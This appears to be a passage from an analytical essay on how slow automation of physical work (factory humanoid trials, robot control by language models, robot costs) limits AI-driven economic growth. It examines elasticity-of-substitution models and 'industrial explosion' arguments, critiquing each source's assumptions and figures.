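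### Factory trials in China and elsewhere

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports several trials from July, all using figures from the robots' makers. In one, PIABOT Robotics' G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory, one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. We can conclude from this with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in 760. At that pace, the robot could still make an error every 2.7 hours. The company also chose which trial to publicise, so the result may be better than usual.

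Another G2 tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part, and the robot's best time was 12.9 seconds. At that speed it would finish 40% more parts an hour, but the average gain is probably smaller.

Aitu, a sewing technology company, makes robots that separate pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing. The robots succeeded 97% of the time on one type of fabric, and over 98% of the resulting sewing met quality standards, so about 95% of attempts produced an acceptable seam. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. But its general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that such robots are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

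The table compares these trials with others that Rivière and Denain describe. Nearly all the figures come from the companies involved.

| Job | Company | Amount of work | Success | Speed compared with a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting brackets | Apptronik and DeepMind | – | 96% | – |
| Electronics factory tasks | PIABOT | 2,283 tasks | 100% | – |
| Tapping seat-belt parts | PIABOT | – | – | Up to 40% faster |
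| Separating one fabric | Aitu | – | 97% | – |
| Inserting battery connectors | CATL | – | 99% | About equal |
| Sorting parcels | Figure | One hour | Over 95% | About a quarter |
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | Over 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% |

A robot can often succeed more often by working more slowly, so its success rate and speed mean little without each other. Comparisons with people also need care. DYNA's robot folded a napkin every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

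DYNA's trial shows that a robot can work all day without human help if its mistakes are harmless. The robot made about five errors in 24 hours, and nobody had to intervene. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, but said people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations.

Car makers are more cautious than the robot companies. BMW has been testing Figure's humanoid in South Carolina, where it moves parts from containers to trolleys. A BMW vice-president said in August 2026 that such robots are "still slower than humans", though improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. BMW's assessment probably deserves more weight than a robot maker's, because BMW would pay for the slow work.

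### Can a language model control a robot?

A robot's planner needs to know something about physical work as well as language. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) describes a test of this knowledge. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined rocket-engine parts, asked language models how to make a small brass part with a milling machine and a lathe, a routine job for a machinist.

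Most of the models missed obvious features of the part or added ones that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features about one time in four, but its plans didn't work. It usually suggested clamping the end that needed a hole, then rotating the clamp to drill there, even though the clamp would still be in the way. Its plans also didn't account for how such a long, thin part would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. Karvonen's solution was to start with a bar four times as thick and cut it down in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal would support the part. Machinists learn this from each other, and it contradicts the usual textbook advice.

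Those models are several generations old, so the test illustrates the problem better than it measures what AI can do today. More recent tests suggest that language models have become better at interpreting images but still struggle to keep track of where things are. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models control of several simulated robots and a real four-legged one. When the models had to move a simulated robot arm themselves, the best completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. On ten of these tasks, a tool for measuring the distance to points in the image raised that model's success rate from 6% to 32%, which means much of its difficulty was in judging position.

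Language models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model and could accept or change its movements. But on the standard tasks, they all did worse than the action model alone, partly because they overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that the action model couldn't do, some language models had some success. A planner that understands the goal may be most useful when the robot faces situations outside its training, as it often would on a farm or building site.

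Speed is also a problem. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models were processing. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a separate network has to handle the movements. With the real four-legged robot, a trained controller did the walking and the models only had to steer, yet none could complete a loop of the office corridors. One model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door.

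A simulated humanoid was the hardest robot to control. No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position, although Anthropic's newer Claude models were somewhat better at balancing it when it started upright. Berman and colleagues conclude that the language models they tested can't control a humanoid without a network already trained to move it.

*Robot-Use Agents* points out that slow internet connections add to the delay between commands, which would be a particular problem at a remote farm or mine. DeepMind has a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself, so its movements don't have to depend on a connection even if its planning does.

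### Are humanoids worth their price?

Humanoids already cost less than many farm and construction machines. Rivière and Denain list February 2026 prices of $13,500 for the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, $20,000 or $500 a month for 1X's Neo, and $130,000 for Figure's robot. The cheaper robots are mostly less capable, so they may not be able to do the same jobs.

The purchase price can matter less than speed and supervision. Suppose that a robot runs 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years, or 18,000 hours in total. A supervisor earns $30 an hour and looks after k robots, each working at a fraction v of human speed. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is then

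(price / 18,000 + $30 / k) / v

| Speed compared with a person | Robots per supervisor | Cost with a $130,000 robot | Cost with a $20,000 robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4 | $59 | $34 |
| 25% | 20 | $35 | $10 |
| 60% | 20 | $15 | $4 |
| 100% | 20 | $9 | $3 |

In the first row, supervision alone costs $30 for each hour's worth of human work, so even a free robot would save nothing if the supervisor and the worker earn the same. At a quarter of human speed, robots save labour only if each supervisor oversees more than four of them. The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and installation, and 18,000 hours may be too generous. Xinhua reports that continuous operation puts heavy demands on components and cooling. A robot used only during the harvest would also spread its price over far fewer hours.

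A humanoid also has to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, said that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Legs are easier to justify on a building site with stairs and rubble than on a flat factory floor, but they also drain batteries. Rivière and Denain put the battery life of the best four-legged robots at two hours at most, against 10 to 20 hours for wheeled ones.

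Much of the automation in mines and on farms doesn't need a human-like body. A computer can already operate a haul truck's steering and brakes directly, so putting a humanoid in the cab would add little. Humanoids would be more useful for the varied work that specialised machines don't do, such as repairing the trucks or fixing wall ties.

Robots are worst at this kind of work. Rivière and Denain looked for robots that could connect cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and visibility is poor. They found none that had attempted the whole job, although several could plug cables into sockets that were easy to reach. A mechanic working inside an engine faces much the same problem and also has to deal with grease and seized bolts. Furniture assembly was even less advanced. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot positioned the planks while a person drove all the screws.

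Simpler robots still greatly outnumber humanoids at work. A Chinese government programme aims to build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids and similar AI-controlled robots by the end of 2026. Amazon alone has deployed over a million robots in its warehouses, though most have limited autonomy. Robots delivered under the Chinese programme may also be used for research or training rather than production. At a training centre in Zhejiang, for example, 40 robots are expected to produce a little over 90 hours of useful practice a day in total, or less than two and a half hours each.

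### Mud, dust, rain and heavy loads

Dust and reflections can impair a robot's vision even indoors, according to Xinhua. Outdoors, mud can cover a camera, rain can make a tool slippery, and the light changes all day. A model can learn to handle some of these conditions if its training includes enough examples, but software can't clean a lens or keep water out of a joint.

Robots can survive harsh conditions. Unitree's humanoid walked through snow at −47°C for several hours, and commercial underwater robots inspect pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres. But these robots were travelling or taking pictures. Rivière and Denain's other examples of work in extreme places, such as driverless haul trucks and inspection drones, also involve little or no handling of objects. All these examples are weak evidence that a robot could replace a hydraulic hose in the rain.

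The robots in the recent factory trials mostly handled light parts, such as brackets and fabric. A robot that can lift a kerbstone needs stronger motors and a heavier frame, and it can do much more damage if it drops the stone or hits someone. The skills may carry over to a larger machine, since DeepMind says its on-device model can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. But a company would still have to build the machine and prove it safe near people.

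The best evidence that skills carry over to new places comes from homes. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and it did almost as well in homes it had never seen as a model trained on those homes. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. If orchards work the same way, recordings from a hundred of them might be enough for a robot to work in the next one. Collecting them would be slower than in homes, though, because an orchard has only one harvest a year. Leaves, bruising and weather may also vary more than conditions inside homes.

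General-purpose models can help in the field before general-purpose robots do. The Michigan State apple robot already finds fruit with a vision network that takes the word "apple" as a prompt, although its suction cups and arms are designed for one job. Engineers can adapt such a network to another crop, which shortens the time needed to develop fruit recognition, but they still have to work out how to pick the fruit quickly without damaging it.

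## How far does slow physical automation hold back economic growth?

If AI takes over most desk work while people still pick fruit and wire houses, the gain to the economy depends on how well extra desk work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Better forecasts can save a grower some spraying, for example, but the grower still needs people to pick the apples. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution. Most of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how large this elasticity is and how long physical work will stay slow to automate.

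### A formula with two inputs

The usual tool is the constant-elasticity production function. With cognitive and physical work as the two inputs, it is

Y = (a · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · P^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, C is the amount of cognitive work and P is the amount of physical work, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a is the share of today's income that pays for cognitive work. The elasticity σ describes how readily buyers switch between the two kinds of work. If the price of physical work rises 1% relative to cognitive work, the ratio of physical to cognitive work they use falls by about σ%.

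Now let AI make cognitive work unlimited while physical work stays fixed, and give each a weight of one half. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

As C grows, the term 0.5/C approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so unlimited cognitive work only doubles output. At an elasticity of 0.2, the exponent is −4 and the limit is 0.5^(−1/4), or about 1.19. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × P, which grows without limit as C grows.

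| Elasticity | Output with twice the cognitive work | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 266 | No limit |

The rows hardly differ when cognitive work has only doubled, so we may learn little from the first years of AI about which row describes the economy.

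When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and a scarce one becomes a weak link, which limits total output because other tasks can't make up for it. Once cognitive work is abundant, the economy gets a one-off gain and then grows at the same rate as physical work. If people and machines together do 3% more physical work each year, output also grows by 3% a year. Slow automation in mines, orchards and building sites would therefore hold back growth.

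Some evidence suggests that the elasticity is below one. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer user has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have increased their spending on it as it got cheaper, and its share would have kept rising. Studies of capital and labour also tend to find elasticities of 0.4 to 0.7. But none of this directly measures how well cognitive work can replace physical work.

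### Jones and Tonetti's model

The January draft of Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) divides production into many tasks instead of two inputs. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once they are cheaper. The gain comes after the switch, as the machines keep improving much faster than people do. Switching brings almost no gain at first, because at that moment people and machines cost the same.

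Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American data since 1950 on productivity and on how income is divided between capital and labour. They also used ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks machines had taken over, which rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. From these they worked out how fast machines must have been improving. Their simulation of the future assumes that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year and that machines' annual rate of improvement is 5 percentage points higher.

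In the simulation, higher output also funds more research, which leads to better machines that take over more tasks, including research tasks. This feedback accelerates growth, but the tasks that people still do hold it back. Output per person is 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti explain the slow pace with a simplified version of the feedback:

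growth rate = g × Y^(Φ−1)

Here g is the growth rate at the start, Y is output relative to the start, and Φ is the strength of the feedback. When Φ is above 1, a bigger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite after 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years. In the January draft Φ was 1.40 and g was 1.4%, which gives almost 180 years. (Infinite output is impossible, of course. It means that growth would continue to accelerate until something outside the model, such as energy or land, stopped it.)

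These numbers have changed over the year. In March, Jones and Tonetti (2026) lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduced the gains to 3% by 2040 and 13% by 2060. They also lowered Φ to 0.95, so growth in their central case no longer explodes. In May, slides for a talk by Jones gave 4% and 15%. The paper came out in November as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

The gain by 2040 has therefore stayed at 3 or 4% through these revisions, but other changes would move it a lot. In the January draft, a one-off 25% rise in research productivity lifts it from 4% to 22%. The March draft is also sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate since 1950. If the true rate was half of those estimates, the minimum speed at which machines outpaced people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

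Jones and Tonetti also do a simpler calculation that resembles the worked example. They suppose that cognitive labour earns a third of national income and that AI makes it unlimited. Output then rises by

(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(σ/(1−σ))

Output would rise to 1.5 times its current level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and to about 1.19 times at 0.3. Software is 2% of the economy, so an unlimited supply of it would add only about 2% to output, even at the higher elasticity.

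A limited gain in output can still produce a boom if it arrives quickly. A 50% rise spread over 20 years adds about 2% a year, but over three years it adds more than 14% a year, and growth then falls back. Scenarios that stop at 2030 may leave out this later slowdown. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 if AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work by then. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Fast growth in 2030 could be temporary, so it would not by itself show that physical work had stopped being a constraint.

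### Does past automation describe general AI?

Jones and Tonetti's central case assumes that AI continues a pattern seen since 1950. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that data from past decades can't reflect what we have learned about AI in the last three to five years. AI may also change research by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

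Coey's second objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. If desk work became nearly free and bricklayers became very expensive, a lot of money and talent would go into bricklaying robots. The end of the bracero programme suggests that this works only when a machine is nearly ready, as the tomato harvester was and a strawberry picker was not. AI engineers might get a machine ready much sooner than the engineers of the 1960s could, but we can't tell from the historical data whether they would.

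Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) raises a more radical objection. It forecasts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the weak-link tasks too, because physical work would no longer be scarce.

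The logic is sound, but the date is doubtful because it depends on the claim that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data. Yet the robots at Mercedes-Benz had weeks of extra training just to sort brackets. Growth of 30% a year is also hard to reconcile with how long companies take to replace equipment. Rio Tinto took 18 years to convert most of its Pilbara trucks, and an economy growing at that rate would become 112 times larger in that time.

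Jones and Tonetti partly address the complaint about past data with a second simulation in their March draft. It assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In his May slides, Jones puts growth in this scenario at 13% by 2040.

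The simulation in this case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that actual growth was still about 2% in September 2026. Starting the simulation today would move every date back by at least six years. The computer industry is also an imperfect model for general AI. Its machines improved quickly at tasks in clean, well-controlled factories, but it is unclear whether machines elsewhere will learn tasks they have never been able to do.

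The economists Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, they argue, would require three things at the same time: fast automation across the whole economy, an enormous AI-driven speedup in research, and continued heavy spending on the things AI makes cheap instead of on goods that need scarce physical inputs or a human being. The last condition is the weak-link argument applied to demand. When the price of legal advice collapses, most households won't buy a hundred times more of it, and they may spend the savings on a new kitchen that someone has to fit.

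Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, which few people would call modest, while growth of 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Workers who lose desk jobs can take physical ones, so the supply of physical work can grow, whereas the worked example held it fixed. Körding and Marinescu model this movement by splitting the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, which correspond closely to cognitive and physical work. In their model, adding intelligence helps less and less when physical capacity doesn't keep up, which they call "intelligence saturation".

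As AI takes over intelligence tasks, it pushes wages in opposite directions. Cheaper intelligence makes physical work more valuable. For example, a restaurant gets more out of each cook when AI helps plan its purchases and marketing. But displaced office workers crowd into physical jobs, where they share a limited stock of tools, vehicles and buildings. In many versions of the model, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall.

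The effect on physical wages depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose the number of physical workers doubles while their equipment stays the same, and physical output grows with the square root of the workforce. One more worker then adds 29% less output than before. With the elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights used earlier, unlimited cognitive work makes each extra unit of physical output four times as valuable, so physical wages would still rise to about 2.8 times their original level. If cognitive and physical output were perfect substitutes, an extra unit of physical output would be worth no more than before, and wages would fall by 29%.

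Körding and Marinescu likewise find that pay is less likely to fall eventually when cognitive and physical output are poor substitutes. So slow physical automation best protects physical workers' pay under the same conditions in which it holds back growth the most. Körding and Marinescu don't present the rise and fall in pay as a prediction, since it depends on parameters that nobody knows precisely.

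A reader commenting on Körding and Marinescu's essay objected that their model leaves out AI's ability to design robots and the factories that build them. This is a serious gap, because if AI can expand the physical sector, physical capacity is no longer a slow-growing input that limits the gains from intelligence. Körding and Marinescu do mention that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. But construction time alone doesn't rule out fast growth, since a stock of factories that doubled every 25.6 months would grow by 38% a year. Whether AI could bring about such an expansion depends on how much human labour would still be needed, which the next section discusses.

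### Where do 11.5 and 92 years come from?

Few models give dates for the automation of physical work, but *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) does. It extends a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Citing Moravec's paradox, Bara adds the assumption that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones.

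The number of years until computers can take over a type of work is then

years = ln(α × L / Q) / g

Here α is the number of computer operations needed to replace one hour of human work, and L is the number of hours to replace each year. Q is the number of operations available per year today, and g is the growth rate of computing. Bara sets L at 10⁹, Q at 10²² and g at 0.2, which compounds to about 22% a year. Cognitive work needs 10¹⁴ operations an hour, and physical work needs 10²¹. This gives

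cognitive work: ln(10) / 0.2 = 11.5 years

physical work: ln(100,000,000) / 0.2 = 92 years

The 80-year gap comes entirely from two assumptions, the growth rate and the claim that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as reasoning. Bara calls the parameters rough estimates. The paper cites ranges of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for skilled movement, so the ratio could be anything from a hundred to ten million. Bara used the top of that range. The table shows the results for other values.

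| Computing needed for physical work, relative to cognitive | Years, with computing growing 22% a year | Years, with computing doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 35 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 46 | 13 |
| 10 million times | 92 | 27 |

The example's starting point is also doubtful. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was about 10²² operations per second in 2025, but the example uses 10²² operations per year, which is nearly 32 million times less. With the per-second figure, computers could already have replaced all the cognitive work in the example, and the physical work would follow in about six years. But the example's 10⁹ hours is the work of only half a million full-time employees. With 3.5 billion workers, roughly the world's workforce, the six years would become 50.

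None of these figures is a useful forecast, because only computing limits robots in the model. Other things, such as a shortage of good training data, seem to hold real robots back more.

Slow physical automation also does little to restrain growth in Bara's example, because the production function has an elasticity of one. With equal weights and computing growing at 20% a year, output grows at about 10% a year after cognitive work is automated, even if people still do all the physical work. Bara focuses mainly on who gets the income. Workers receive half of it in the decades between the two dates and nothing after the second.

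### A thousand times more remote workers

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimated how much economic output would rise if AI made the remote workforce 1,000 times larger. He used a language model that classified about 34% of tasks as ones people could do remotely. The result depends on how easily remote work can substitute for in-person work. Output would rise to between 1.5 and 3 times today's level if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and to about 300 times if it were 10.

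The formula from the start of this section reproduces most of these results. With a weight of 0.34 and a thousandfold increase in cognitive work, output is multiplied by 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 303 at an elasticity of 10. The low case can go as high as 3 because workers whose remote tasks AI takes over could move to in-person jobs, but reaching 3 would require the amount of in-person work to double.

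The high elasticity estimate relies on data from the pandemic. Barnett fitted the production function to American figures from 2008 onwards, and most of the useful variation came when about a third of the workforce suddenly moved online. Output held up fairly well, which suggests that remote work can substitute well for in-person work. But the tasks that moved online were the ones people could most easily do from home. The fact that accountants can work from home doesn't show whether they can replace bricklayers. Government stimulus also supported output at the time, which makes the switch look less disruptive than it was. Both problems push the estimate up.

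A further problem would remain even with perfect data. An elasticity measured from small changes may not hold for a thousandfold one. Imagine that customers don't much mind which industry they buy from, but that each industry needs a fixed proportion of in-person work. As remote work gets cheaper, customers switch to the industries that use a lot of it, and in the data this looks like easy substitution. Now suppose that even the least hands-on industry needs in-person work for a quarter of its inputs. In-person work makes up 66% of today's inputs, so if all of it went to that industry, output could reach at most

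0.66 / 0.25 = 2.6 times today's level

Customers would by then have given up houses and fresh fruit for accounting and films, so even this is generous.

The low estimate isn't a firm lower bound either. Barnett took 0.5 from research on how people in developing countries divide their spending between food and other goods, which has little to do with AI. Jones and Tonetti now use 0.3, and at that elasticity a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output by only about 20% if nobody changed jobs. The pandemic evidence therefore does little to support the 300-fold figure. An elasticity below one looks much more likely, but the choice between 0.2 and 0.5 still depends on studies of other inputs.

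### Measurements that would narrow the range

The elasticity will become easier to estimate as AI makes cognitive work much cheaper, because the effect of the lower price on spending depends heavily on the elasticity. One example is an economy that spends half its income on cognitive work when the price of that work falls tenfold.

| Elasticity | Share of spending on cognitive work after the price falls |
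| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 91% |

Economists could look for this pattern in fields where AI has already cut costs, such as translation and routine programming. They would have to adjust for quality, since a cheap translation is a different product if no one is accountable for its mistakes. They would also need separate results for industries such as construction, health care and retail, because a national average can hide the industry that will become the bottleneck. The test needs large price falls, for the same reason that the rows of the first table differ so little in the left-hand columns.

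Researchers also need better measurements of automation rates. They could replace ChatGPT's estimates with records of the hours worked on each task at a sample of firms, and continue those records past 2023. If the rate rose sharply for office tasks but stayed the same on farms and building sites, that would show that AI had broken the historical pattern only for cognitive work.

For physical work, the most useful measure would be annual growth in the combined output of people and machines, in units such as tonnes moved, walls built and hectares picked. Researchers could then see how this growth responds when wages in physical jobs rise. If orchards and builders adopt new machines within two or three years of a wage increase, Coey's argument about research aimed at bottlenecks becomes much more convincing. If they mostly cut production, as the strawberry growers did in the 1960s, the weak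 links will last longer.

Following office workers who lose their jobs to AI would also help. Körding and Marinescu suggest watching the share of workers in intelligence jobs as an early sign of pressure on wages. But a former analyst who becomes an electrician's apprentice may add little for several years, so the economy could have many willing workers and still be short of electricians. The surveys should therefore record what these people produce and earn as well as where they go.

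## Could AI that does all desk work quickly automate physical work too?

Growth models in which scarce physical work holds back output usually assume that abundant desk work does little to make it less scarce. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argue that AI able to do all desk work would go on to automate physical work too. Machines would then build more machines with little human labour, and physical output would grow very fast. The argument has five steps:

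1. An AI that can do every remote job can also operate machines, since people already fly drones and perform surgery from a distance.
2. It can design better machines, and direct unskilled people until those machines are ready.
3. Robots would cost little compared with the workers they replace.
4. Factories could then turn out more factories, robots and chips without having to find workers.
5. Physical output would grow as fast as the machines can copy themselves.

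Step 1 is partly true by definition. Someone who steers a robot arm from another city is a remote worker, so an AI that can do all remote work can steer the arm. But today's language models write software well, while the ones Berman and colleagues tested mostly failed to move a simulated arm around a kitchen. An AI might take over programming and accounting years before it could run a robot, and the argument wouldn't yet apply to it. Binder expects the abilities to arrive together, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

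Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At a quarter of human speed, it would take 24 weeks, or longer if a supervisor also had to be paid. Both payback periods are much shorter than the two to four years in the worked example for driverless haul trucks.

### AI-directed human labour

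Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, and the first needs no new robots. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would advise them as they worked and coordinate whole projects. The estimated gain is about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, organisations would be three times as productive, and office staff moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce.

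The factor of three for organisations looks too high. It assumes that AI could raise an average firm to the level of one near the top, but some firms do well because of their location or the prices they can charge. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 essay series, draws on research in which management, research, computing and workers' education explain only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. Closing that third of the gap between an average American factory and one at the 90th percentile would raise output by about 12%.

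Doubling the number of manual workers would be hard too. If 34% of tasks are remote, as in Barnett's estimate, moving everyone who does them into in-person work would increase in-person labour by only about half. The total gain would then be a factor of 2 × 1.12 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

That would still be an enormous gain. The potential is easiest to see on building sites, where crews lose time waiting for bricks or for other trades, which better planning could prevent. It is harder to see how advice could double the speed of an experienced apple picker.

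### From robot factories to very small machines

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers. Many kinds of machine, spread across many factories, make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot has to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, or manufacturing at very small scales, where machines could copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that this shows physical things can double very fast, but calls it weak evidence about what AI could build. Machines also depend on metal that has to be mined and smelted, whereas fruit flies find their food ready-made.

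### How quickly could robots double?

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the first doublings might take about a year each. They estimate this in two ways, first from how long a robot must work to earn the cost of making it, and second from how long the economy's physical capital takes to produce goods worth as much as itself.

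A rough version of the second method uses American figures for 2017. Equipment, buildings and infrastructure used in production were worth about $34 trillion, and annual output was about $19.5 trillion, so the capital would take about 1.7 years to produce its own value. Running factories at night would shorten that time. But much of that output was health care, meals and other services, which can't be turned into robots.

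The appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* ends with a longer estimate of "a few years". It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

The difference between one year and a few years matters because Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate. Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every k doublings, the time for all the doublings together is

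kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT

With T = 1 and k = 3, all later doublings together would take six years. With T = 3 and k = 5, they would take 30 years. Physical limits would end the process sooner, but depending on these values, the model can produce an explosion within a few years or one that takes a generation. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and found no trustworthy data on how fast robots get cheaper.

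### What the input-output tables show

Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has a doctorate in physics. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables to estimate growth. These tables record what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment, and how fast they wear out.

With only one industry, the calculation would be

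growth rate = (1 − m − w) / k

Here, for each dollar of output, m is the value of materials used up and w is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, while k is the value of equipment needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If m is 0.50, w is 0.05 and k is 0.80, output grows at a rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years. The model has no wages, because machines do all the work, and no consumption.

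The full version covers 398 industries and calculates which mix of them could grow fastest. In that mix, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with about 6% in America today. The table shows the growth rates as doubling times for increasingly realistic versions of the calculation.

| Assumption added at each step | Years to double at today's operating hours | Years to double running day and night |
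| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes a month and buildings six months to come into use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline figure of one year therefore holds only if owners reinvest almost everything. In the series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time at today's operating hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, a larger effect than Binder's article suggests.

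The method is well established, and data from other rich countries give similar results, but the inputs vary more in quality. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. That figure relies partly on estimates by Anthropic's Claude of how far each type of equipment could be simplified, which are not based on measurements.

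Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, and changing it would take time. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. It would grow slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Robot production would grow faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. If new capital took a year to come into use and the economy invested 30% of its output, the first doubling of energy production would take nearly seven years.

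These figures assume an ideal planner who directs investment in every industry, and robots that work well from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes and early robots would break down, although some of the necessary factories might already exist by then.

### How much of the work needs a body?

The series also examines what people do in the industries an expanding machine economy would need. It uses O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to break their jobs into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it. The table splits the manual work by setting.

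| Type of work | Share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | About 53% |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% |
| Manual field work | About 11% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% |

Manual work is 33% of the total, and field work is 32% of manual work. An industrial explosion could happen while people still pick fruit by hand, because an economy devoted to building machines doesn't need more fruit.

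The breakdown also offers a possible answer to the weak-link argument. Binder reasons that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By the same reasoning, if robots did everything except manual field work and repairs, which together make up about 17% of the work, production could still grow about sixfold.

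That is probably too generous, because tasks don't separate so neatly. A pipefitter who no longer fills in forms still has to be on site to fit the pipes. Displaced office workers would also have to learn trades and move to where the work is. Even so, a few hard-to-automate tasks probably wouldn't prevent the first doubling or two.

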